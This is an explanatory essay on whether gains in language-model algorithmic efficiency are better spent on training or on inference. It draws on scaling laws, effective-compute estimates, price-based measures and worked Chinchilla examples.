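# Spending gains in algorithmic efficiency on training or on inference

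## What a saving in compute is and how it can be spent

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods, rather than better chips, let an AI system reach the same result with less computation. These methods range from the design of the neural network to the choice of training text. A developer can use the computing power saved to train a more capable model, or to run models of the current standard more cheaply and in greater numbers. AI companies face this choice whenever they plan a new model. The choice also matters to forecasters because it affects how fast AI might advance once AI systems do much of the AI research.

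### Training and inference

Compute is the amount of calculation, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A large language model uses compute in training and in inference. During training, the developer feeds the model text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts its parameters, the numbers it learns, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. During inference, the finished model reads a prompt and writes an answer one token at a time, and its parameters no longer change.

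Two rules of thumb give the compute for each stage. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations in a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Passing one token through the network takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training needs a second, backward pass as well, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about 4 FLOP more. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

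training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token read or written

For example, DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the first rule, its training took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. By the second rule, each token at inference takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, roughly a four-billionth of the training compute.

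Both rules leave out the compute used to relate each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues ignored it because it was small for the models they studied. In a network as wide as Chinchilla, it would equal the compute that the inference rule does count at a context of about 100,000 tokens (calculated from their formula), so the rule undercounts badly for very long documents.

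### Compute-optimal training

Developers score a language model in training by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues found that multiplying the model size, dataset size or compute budget by a given factor cuts the loss by a fixed proportion, as long as the other two aren't limiting the model. Doubling the number of parameters, for instance, cut the loss by only about 5%, but the pattern held over several orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten). Researchers call a curve fitted to such results a scaling law, and a developer can use one to predict the result of a large run from a series of small ones.

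Training compute depends on the product of N and D, so a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Compute-optimal training uses the combination with the lowest loss. Kaplan and colleagues thought that most of any extra compute should go into size, with a tenfold budget used to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens and one with 1 trillion parameters on 21.2 trillion, which led to the common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

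Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, but it correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It also needed only about a quarter of the compute to run. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that these were their only two comparable runs at large scale.

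The 20-to-1 rule is a result from 2022, and it answers a narrow question: which model is best for a given training budget, if nobody counts the cost of running it. Developers who expect heavy use go well past it. They overtrain, which means that they train a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal so that it will be cheaper to run. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) noted that recent models, Meta's Llama 3 family in particular, had taken in ten times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. The models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters that *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes were still improving after as many as 15 trillion tokens. For the smaller of these, that comes to nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The two rules of thumb give the costs:

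| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Inference compute per token (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |

The three models took fairly similar amounts of compute to train, but their compute per token differs by a factor of 35 between the top and bottom rows. The models are not equally good, and Llama 3 had two more years of research behind it than the others, so the table compares only their compute.

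### Efficiency and effective compute

Training efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Inference efficiency, which some authors call runtime efficiency, is how little compute it takes to run a model of a given capability. The natural measure for both is the one Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) apply to training in *Algorithmic progress in language models*: a method is twice as good if it gets the same benchmark result from half the compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, concentrated on training because they cared more about what systems could be built than what they cost to run. Much of the later literature has done the same, and there is less data on inference.

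Effective compute is the physical training compute multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since some reference date. Hernandez and Brown describe it as the compute a developer would have needed to reach today's results by scaling up the old methods. In their example, the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 while training became 25 times as efficient, so effective compute rose by a factor of 7.5 million. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines growth of about 4.5 times a year in physical compute with about 3 times a year in efficiency, so effective compute grows more than tenfold a year.

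Suppose a new method makes training four times as efficient. The developer of Chinchilla could then train an equally good model with 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 5.9 × 10²³. Or it could use the full 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP and get an effective compute of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The new model should then be as good as one trained with that much compute under the old method, which by the 20-to-1 rule would have about 140 billion parameters and be trained on 2.8 trillion tokens. Whether the new model would also be as large, and so as expensive to run, depends on the kind of improvement. The developer could also choose something in between, such as using half the original compute and doubling the effective compute.

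Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the two readings the access effect, where a given performance takes less investment, and the performance effect, where a given investment yields more performance. They were writing about competition, where the access effect lets smaller developers catch up with last year's best models while the performance effect keeps the largest investors ahead. A single company has both effects available and must decide how much of each to take.

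*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective compute is relative to a chosen measure of performance, so "4× relative to GPT-4's test loss" has a definite meaning but "4×" alone does not. The gain can also vary with the size of the run, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats it as a function of the training budget. Under that definition, the gain from matching the old performance with less compute can differ from the gain from training a larger effective run. The first is the gain at the old level of performance, while the second is the gain at a higher level, where there may be no measurements yet.

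### Four uses for the gain

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe two ways an AI company can use a gain in training efficiency. It can build a model that performs as well as the last one but runs faster and at lower cost, which they say is mostly what OpenAI did in going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Or it can build a better model at the same or a higher cost, as OpenAI did in going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They observe that developers do both but are much more excited by the second, and tend to adopt the most powerful model available for their own work.

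Using less compute to train a model does not by itself reduce the compute needed to run it. For that, the model must also have fewer parameters or use fewer operations per token. But the developer can still use the compute saved in training for inference. In the fourfold example, the saving is 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, enough for Chinchilla to read or write about 3 trillion tokens (calculated from the rule of thumb).

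A developer can also use the gain to finish training sooner. Training a leading model can occupy large data centres for months, and on fixed hardware, a run that needs less compute takes less time. Eth and Davidson imagine a developer whose training runs take two months and whose methods become 30 times as efficient. Its next run could take a third as long, about 20 days, and still use ten times as much effective compute. They raise this possibility because long training runs might slow a period of very fast progress.

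Developers can also use the gain for research. Experiment compute is the compute a developer uses to test ideas, rather than for the final training run. If each trial needs a quarter of the compute, the same budget covers four times as many trials, or the same number at a larger scale. As an extreme case, Eth and Davidson note that if a laptop could train a system the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Developers can learn a good deal about large runs from small trials. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

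These four uses (a model of equal quality that needs less compute, a better model, a shorter run, more experiments) draw on the same hardware, so more of one leaves less for the others, though a developer can mix them in any proportion. Some gains also carry over between uses. A method that reduces the compute needed for the final run will usually do the same for trial runs, so the developer can run some extra experiments however it uses the rest of the saving.

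### Why the split matters

A developer trains a model once, and every copy benefits, but inference uses more compute with each token. By the usual rules of thumb, training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, regardless of the number of parameters. Cumulative inference compute therefore overtakes training compute once the model has handled about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens, which a service handling 100 billion tokens a day would reach in six weeks.

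Inference over the lifetime of a model often takes far more compute than its training, according to *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023). The paper concludes that the best balance between the two depends on how much use the developer expects. A model built to show what is possible, and then run a few thousand times, should use as little compute as possible in training, while one that will serve the public for a year should use little compute to run. The compute needed to run models is a current concern. Epoch AI's list of its findings, *AI scaling*, includes an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

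On the other hand, improving the trained model improves every copy at once, and there can be a great many copies. Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. The rules of thumb give a similar figure of about 445,000 copies for a model of any size trained on 15 trillion tokens over 90 days. This assumes that ten words are 13 tokens and, generously, that the chips work as efficiently in inference as they did in training.

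Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* describes a developer that uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10²⁶ FLOP for inference. If the developer doubles the inference compute, it can run twice as many copies and get twice the output. If it doubles the training compute, each copy produces more output from the same inference compute. The size of this gain depends on the exchange rate c, the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of inference compute that one extra OOM of training compute saves at equal performance. Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty, and at that value doubling the training compute also doubles the output. Doubling both therefore gives four times the output from twice the total compute. The calculation assumes that the price of output doesn't fall as output grows, and the trade-off between training and inference compute holds only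 over a few OOMs.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied the best split in several ways. Measurements of past efficiency gains show how much compute has been saved in training and in inference, but not how best to use it. The training and inference gains are also not independent, because an improvement in one often saves compute in the other. A developer can use scaling laws to calculate an exact optimum if it can say how many tokens the model will handle and trusts the curves beyond the runs they were fitted to. More concretely, controlled experiments hold performance fixed on a task, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and measure how much inference compute makes up for a given amount of training compute. The ratio may differ for other tasks.

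The growth models that economists and forecasters use cover the special case in which the copies are AI researchers. Forecasters can use them to compare a larger research staff with a more capable one, and to work out whether progress on fixed hardware would speed up on its own, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion. The results depend heavily on a few quantities that nobody has measured well. The last source of evidence is what developers did with earlier gains. Developers know their own costs better than outsiders do, so their choices are informative, but they were also responding to chip shortages, rivals and what paying customers wanted.

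## Measurements of the savings in training and in inference

### Training compute at a fixed capability

To measure training efficiency, researchers choose a level of performance and track how much compute developers need to reach it as methods improve. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition, using the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network that won a leading image-classification contest in 2012. By 2019, developers could match that accuracy with one forty-fourth of the training compute, so efficiency had grown by a factor of about 1.7 per year.

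Ho and colleagues did the same for language, fitting a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of a little under 3 each year. They credited the transformer with a sevenfold gain, about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many tests on a single scale of capability, so that they could compare models that never sat the same test. Their main method gives about 6 times a year, and two alternatives give 10 and 20. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published a post called *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. Catch-up progress is the fall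 in the compute needed to reach a level that some earlier model has already reached. The post's median estimate is 16 times a year. At the lower end are Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), whose *Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns* again gives about 3. An essay on software progress from Epoch AI collects these figures and adds a best guess that tries to allow for all stages of training:

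| Estimate | Gain in training efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, language models to 2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI's post, overall guess | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI's essay, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The last two ranges are 80% intervals and the others are 95% intervals, but all of them are very wide.

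### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the method. One approach is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Usually only a handful of models qualify, so a single pair can produce an absurd slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI's essay points out that, taken literally, this is a gain of 5¹² (about 240 million) times a year. The MIRI post uses medians to limit the effect of such outliers, and its author notes in the comments that several capability bands without the most suspect models still show gains of 16 to 26 times a year.

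The other approach fits an equation relating performance to compute and date. This uses more of the data, but it usually assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any one time. The developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, so some of the effect of one can be wrongly attributed to the other. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this might reduce Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress by about a factor of ten.

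The studies also differ in what they count. Better training data raises performance for the same compute, and so does distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. One example in Epoch AI's essay is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. A dataset that includes distilled models will therefore show fast progress, although some studies that tried to exclude them also found high rates.

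Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a capability that a larger model already has. But as Epoch AI notes, it doesn't let a developer who has never trained beyond 10²⁵ FLOP reach a higher capability with that amount. To the extent that catch-up rates come from distillation, they therefore describe a saving that developers can use to match existing models with less compute, but not to build better ones.

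None of these estimates fully covers post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length, because developers publish little about the compute it takes. Some developers also aim their training at the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. A rate of several times a year seems likely, since quite different methods give similar estimates, but the evidence isn't strong enough to choose between 3 and 10 times a year.

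### Reading inference savings from prices

Measuring inference efficiency directly requires knowing how many operations each model uses per answer, but developers of the leading models rarely publish even the number of parameters. Researchers instead track the lowest price at which a customer can get a given benchmark score.

A price can fall because the provider does the same work with fewer operations, buys better chips, or accepts a thinner margin because a rival has cut its price. It can also fall because the developer overtrained a smaller model until it reached the same score, which saves money on inference by spending more on training.

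Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The annual rate of decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and the score. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, attributes the size of these falls partly to hardware, pricing, distillation and overtraining.

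The price per token is also an incomplete measure, because recent models may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so a model with cheap tokens can be expensive to use. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the cost of completing tasks fell 13-fold per year, based on the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget at each level of performance.

The number of tokens needed to reach a given score can also fall. A score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* Token counts don't depend on profit margins, but a token from one model may take much more compute than a token from another.

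### The price of a benchmark score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs). They then estimated how fast the resulting price fell for a given score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

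To remove the effect of profit margins, they looked separately at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They also took out the improvement in hardware, which lowers the cost of a given amount of computing by about 30% a year. The table gives the factor by which the price fell each year, with 90% intervals:

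| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | too few models |

Overall, the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 a year to algorithms, but they define algorithmic progress broadly, to include distillation and better training data. The figure also depends on which models are included. With every open-weight model included, the hardware-adjusted price of a GPQA Diamond score did not fall (the estimated factor is 0.85, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.7). Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many of the additional models were built for speed or for other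 tasks. This is plausible, but it means that the factor of 3 describes the best models for the price, not open-weight models in general.

Prices fell fastest for the highest GPQA Diamond scores, by a factor of 31 per year in the top band compared with 1.7 in the lowest.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The leading models had become larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning. This cost can rise even as inference gets cheaper. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, so the cost of achieving the best score rises tenfold.

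The share of the progress that came from this extra spending varies by benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant. On the mathematics test, spending mattered much less. A run costing $0.10 could match the score of a run that had cost $1.00 about three months earlier.

### Slower falls across the whole market

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline. Zhu built a price index like those statistical agencies use for computers, which estimates monthly price changes at constant quality. The index combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year (a factor of 1.7), with an interval from 10% to 59%.

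Most of the gap arises because Gundlach and colleagues tracked the models with the best combination of score and price, while Zhu's index covers all the benchmarked models on sale, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. For a developer deciding how to use an efficiency gain, the best models are the better guide to what is technically possible. But in Zhu's data, even the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year, depending on the level. Zhu's figures also cover different months from Gundlach's, and because they are per token, they miss any change in the number of tokens a model uses. The index fell in steps when new models arrived. Half of the total change came in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

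Zhu's result is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale showed signs that newer models might have seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but a price index also depends on the distances between them, and under one common correction for measurement error the estimated annual fall shrank from 53% to 30%.

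The price of a completed task would be a more useful measure, since customers want finished work rather than tokens. Zhu tried to calculate it by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The three resulting series differ on whether the price rose or fell, and all their intervals include zero. Zhu has withdrawn a result for completed tasks that appeared in an earlier version of the paper. The three series don't contradict Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold annual fall, because Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind it.

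### Gains that grow with scale

A single annual rate suggests that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one, and some methods do. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, researchers at MIT removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The improvements included newer ways of encoding word order and of normalising the signals inside the network. Most of them reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. When the original switch to the transformer is included, the separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold.

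The compute saved by switching to the transformer grew with scale. The MIT group trained transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the leading design for language before 2017) at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By contrast, a modern transformer and a 2017-style one improved at nearly the same rate as compute increased.

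Switching from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens also helps more at larger scales. The two rules nearly agree for small runs, but Kaplan's becomes less accurate as the compute budget grows.

The MIT group extrapolated these results to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, which is well below that of the largest runs, and could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The transformer contributed 352-fold and the new rule 3.7-fold, together 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The remaining improvements come to about 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 9% a year. Ho and colleagues, by contrast, attributed a fifth of the progress to the transformer. If the MIT estimate is right, much of the progress that looks like a steady stream of new ideas came from using two ideas in ever larger runs.

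However, the conclusion extrapolates to runs of about 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs. The experiments also left out post-training and did not test improvements in data. Epoch AI notes in its essay that capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

A group at XLab, a research lab at the University of Chicago, reached a similar conclusion from experiments and published results. As Josephson (2025) describes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the group tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three methods that help at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. The group estimated that the transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain in large runs, and that perhaps 99% of all historical gains came from methods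 that need scale. These larger figures came from the literature, so they are only partly independent of the MIT work.

Multi-query attention, one of the methods XLab tested, gave no gain in training. It reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. This saving mattered little for the small models of 2019 but became important as models grew, which shows that gains in inference can also depend on scale.

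### The dispute over mixture-of-experts models

Researchers disagree about how to count the savings from mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and use only a few for each token, so a large model can run with the compute of a much smaller one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* takes a twofold gain in training efficiency from the literature and treats it as the same at every scale.

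Critics argue that this estimate is too low. A mixture-of-experts model does best with more training text per active parameter than an ordinary (dense) model, so comparing the two at the same ratio puts it at a disadvantage. By their reading of one set of experiments, when each design gets its own best ratio, a model that uses one-eighth of its experts at a time has a threefold advantage over a dense model, and one that uses one thirty-second has a sixfold advantage. If they are right, the improvements outside the two large changes add up to more than the MIT total allows.

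Prices offer some indirect evidence that this advantage also depends on size. Gundlach and colleagues compared open-weight models and found that dense models were the cheapest way to get the lowest scores on GPQA Diamond, while mixture-of-experts models offered the best value at many of the higher scores. They suggest that each expert must be above some minimum size to be useful. But the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and had other improvements, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the design.

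DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total parameters, shows how much a large developer can save by combining such methods. Josephson notes that its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. In Josephson's view, the methods that contributed most to this saving work best at scale.

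### The effect of scale on the choice

If a gain is larger in larger runs, a developer who wants a cheap, small model benefits less from it. In the LSTM experiments, switching to the transformer would have saved a developer a factor of 7.9 at the higher loss and a factor of 29 at the lower loss.

Suppose that a new method needs half the compute to match an old run of 10²¹ FLOP, a quarter to match one of 10²³ and an eighth to match one of 10²⁵. A developer whose current model took 10²³ FLOP could rebuild it with a quarter of the compute. Replacing its small model, which took 10²¹ FLOP, would save only half. If the developer used the full 10²³ FLOP to train a better model, its effective compute would rise by a factor of about 5.1 (interpolating between the assumed figures). The factor is higher than 4 because the method saves a larger share of the compute when matching larger runs.

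Gains of this kind therefore favour the better model. A developer can partly avoid this difficulty by using the new method in a large run and then distilling the result into a small model, but it has to pay for the large run first. *The Price of Progress* reports a faster fall in the price of high scores, which fits this pattern, though competition and distillation could also have caused it.

### How much of the price fall came from extra training

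The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody has measured the gains from better inference methods separately from those from extra training. *The Price of Progress* excludes hardware and most of the effect of competition from its figure of about 3 times a year, but the figure includes any gains from training small models for longer.

This could be a large share. Tadepalli cites Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute, which puts the exchange rate c between 0.5 and 1. If developers had increased the training compute of their cheap models by 4.5 times a year, the growth rate of physical training compute overall, and used all of the increase to make the models smaller, inference would have become 2.1 to 4.5 times cheaper each year (4.5^0.5 to 4.5^1) without any new methods. The threefold fall lies within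 that range.

This is only an upper limit on the effect overtraining might have had. Some of the extra training will have gone into better performance, and developers can't shrink a model indefinitely without losing capability. But it means that a threefold annual fall in price is not good evidence of a threefold annual improvement in inference methods. Tadepalli observes that the figure is close to the estimated rate for training, treats the two as agreeing, and combines them with other estimates into a rate of about 2.5 times a year, which is used in a model of AI research. The two figures may agree partly because the inference figure includes savings that came from extra training.

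To settle the matter, researchers would need to know the training compute of each model whose price they track, including the compute for any larger model it was distilled from. They could estimate some of this for open-weight models from published parameter and token counts, but the developers of the leading closed models publish neither.

Measurements at a fixed score also cannot show a fall in price when a capability is new, because there is no earlier price to compare with. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that the spending needed to reach a given score is finite only if the model can reach that score. These methods can therefore measure the value of a cheaper version of an existing model, but will miss much of the value of a better one.

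## How training efficiency and inference efficiency affect each other

Better training methods often reduce the compute needed for inference, and more efficient inference can reduce the compute needed for training. How much inference compute a training method saves depends on whether it gets more out of each parameter or each training token, because of the two, only the number of parameters affects the compute needed to run the finished model.

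### Gains per parameter and per token

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss L of a language model with a formula that has one term for parameters and one for tokens:

L = E + A / N^u + B / D^v

E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters (N), and the third is the loss added by training on too few tokens (D). Researchers estimate the constants A, B, u and v from many training runs.

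Ho and colleagues added progress to this formula by treating better methods as extra resources. Suppose that a new method makes each parameter worth a of the old ones and each token worth b of the old ones. The formula becomes:

L = E + A / (aN)^u + B / (bD)^v

The model now performs as if it had aN parameters and had been trained on bD tokens, which Ho and colleagues call its effective parameters and effective data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute is 6 × aN × bD, or ab times the physical compute. A method with a = 4 and a method with b = 4 therefore both make training four times as efficient. Only the first can also reduce inference compute, which is about 2 × N FLOP per token, because it allows a smaller model.

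### What a fourfold gain does to the cost per token

The results in this subsection are an original derivation from the formula and the two rules of thumb for compute, not a published finding.

Suppose first that the developer wants a model exactly as good as the old one. The new model needs the same number of effective parameters and effective tokens as before, so it can have N/a parameters and train on D/b tokens. Training compute falls by a factor of ab, and inference compute per token falls by a factor of a. This holds for any values of u and v.

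If the developer instead uses the same training compute as before, its best model has the same effective size and effective data as the best model the old method could produce with ab times the compute. Under Hoffmann's rule, parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion (u and v are equal), so effective parameters and effective tokens each grow by a factor of √(ab). The actual number of parameters is √(ab)/a = √(b/a) times the old number.

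The table applies this to a fourfold gain in training efficiency, with all costs relative to the old model:

| Kind of gain | a | b | Training cost, equal capability | Cost per token, equal capability | Cost per token, equal training compute (better model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter gain | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Balanced gain | 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Data gain | 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 2 |

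For Chinchilla, with its 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the new models would be:

| Kind of gain | Equal capability | Equal training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter gain | 17.5 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 35 billion parameters, 2.8 trillion tokens |
| Balanced gain | 35 billion parameters, 0.7 trillion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
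| Data gain | 70 billion parameters, 0.35 trillion tokens | 140 billion parameters, 0.7 trillion tokens |

With a parameter gain, even the better model costs half as much per token as the old one, so the developer doesn't have to choose between a better model and a cheaper one. With a data gain, the developer does have to choose, because a model that only matches the old one costs the same to run, and a better one costs twice as much.

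Whatever the kind of gain, the better model costs twice as much per token as the cheaper one the developer could have built with the same method. This factor, √(ab), is the usual increase in per-token cost for a larger compute-optimal model. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same calculation in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) for a tenfold increase in training compute, which increases the compute used in deployment by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold. Total costs would also rise about threefold for a company that already spends most of its compute on inference.

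The figures in the last column of the first table assume equal exponents. Under Kaplan's rule, which favours parameters, the better model would cost 0.7, 1.4 or 2.8 times as much per token as the old one for the three kinds of gain. With the exponents that Ho and colleagues estimated, which favour data, the figures are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.7. The three gains rank the same way in both cases, but after a balanced gain the better model would be somewhat more expensive to run than the old one under Kaplan's rule and somewhat cheaper with the estimated exponents.

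The kind of gain also changes the best number of training tokens per parameter, by a factor of a/b. In the Chinchilla example, this ratio rises from 20 to 80 with a parameter gain and falls to 5 with a data gain. A developer could tell which kind of gain it has by repeating Hoffmann's experiments with the new method. Mixture-of-experts models would count as a parameter gain on this test if they do best with more tokens per active parameter.

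Some improvements, including Hoffmann's own rule, don't fit the formula. The rule showed developers how to divide their compute better between parameters and tokens, without making any parameter or token more valuable. Ho and colleagues calculate that switching to it from Kaplan's rule reduced the training compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The switch also reduced the compute needed to run models, as Chinchilla showed.

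### Does a fourfold gain in training make inference two to four times cheaper?

Davidson and Houlden say in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) that Hoffmann's results imply that when training becomes 4 times as efficient, running a model becomes 2 to 4 times as efficient.

Davidson and Houlden get the lower figure by assuming that all progress comes from making models smaller. If a model can be Z times smaller with no loss of performance, each token takes 1/Z as much compute in both training and inference. By Hoffmann's rule, the smaller model also needs only 1/Z as many training tokens, so training becomes Z² times as efficient. A fourfold gain in training therefore corresponds to a twofold gain at inference. The upper figure covers other kinds of progress, which they think often speed up training and inference about equally.

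These two figures match the first two rows of the table. A smaller model that matches the old performance with fewer training tokens is a balanced gain, although Davidson and Houlden describe it only as a reduction in size. With the old methods, a model with half the parameters and half the tokens would be worse. For it to be as good, each token must also be worth twice as much. If the method improves only the parameters, the developer still needs all the old tokens, and the gain at inference is fourfold.

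The range leaves out the data gain, which makes training four times as efficient but doesn't change inference. With that case included, a fourfold gain in training efficiency improves inference efficiency by a factor of 1 to 4. The claim is right only if parameter gains make up at least half of progress on a logarithmic scale.

The best available evidence is weak, but it suggests that training efficiency has improved mostly through better use of data rather than of parameters. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to language models, the central estimates imply that each training token became about 2.5 times as effective every year and each parameter only about 6% more effective (calculated from their published coefficients). If a fourfold gain in training efficiency were split the same way, inference would become only about 1.1 times as efficient. Of the improvement between a 2012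 recurrent network and GPT-3, Ho and colleagues attribute 17% to better use of data, 2% to better use of parameters, and the rest to scale.

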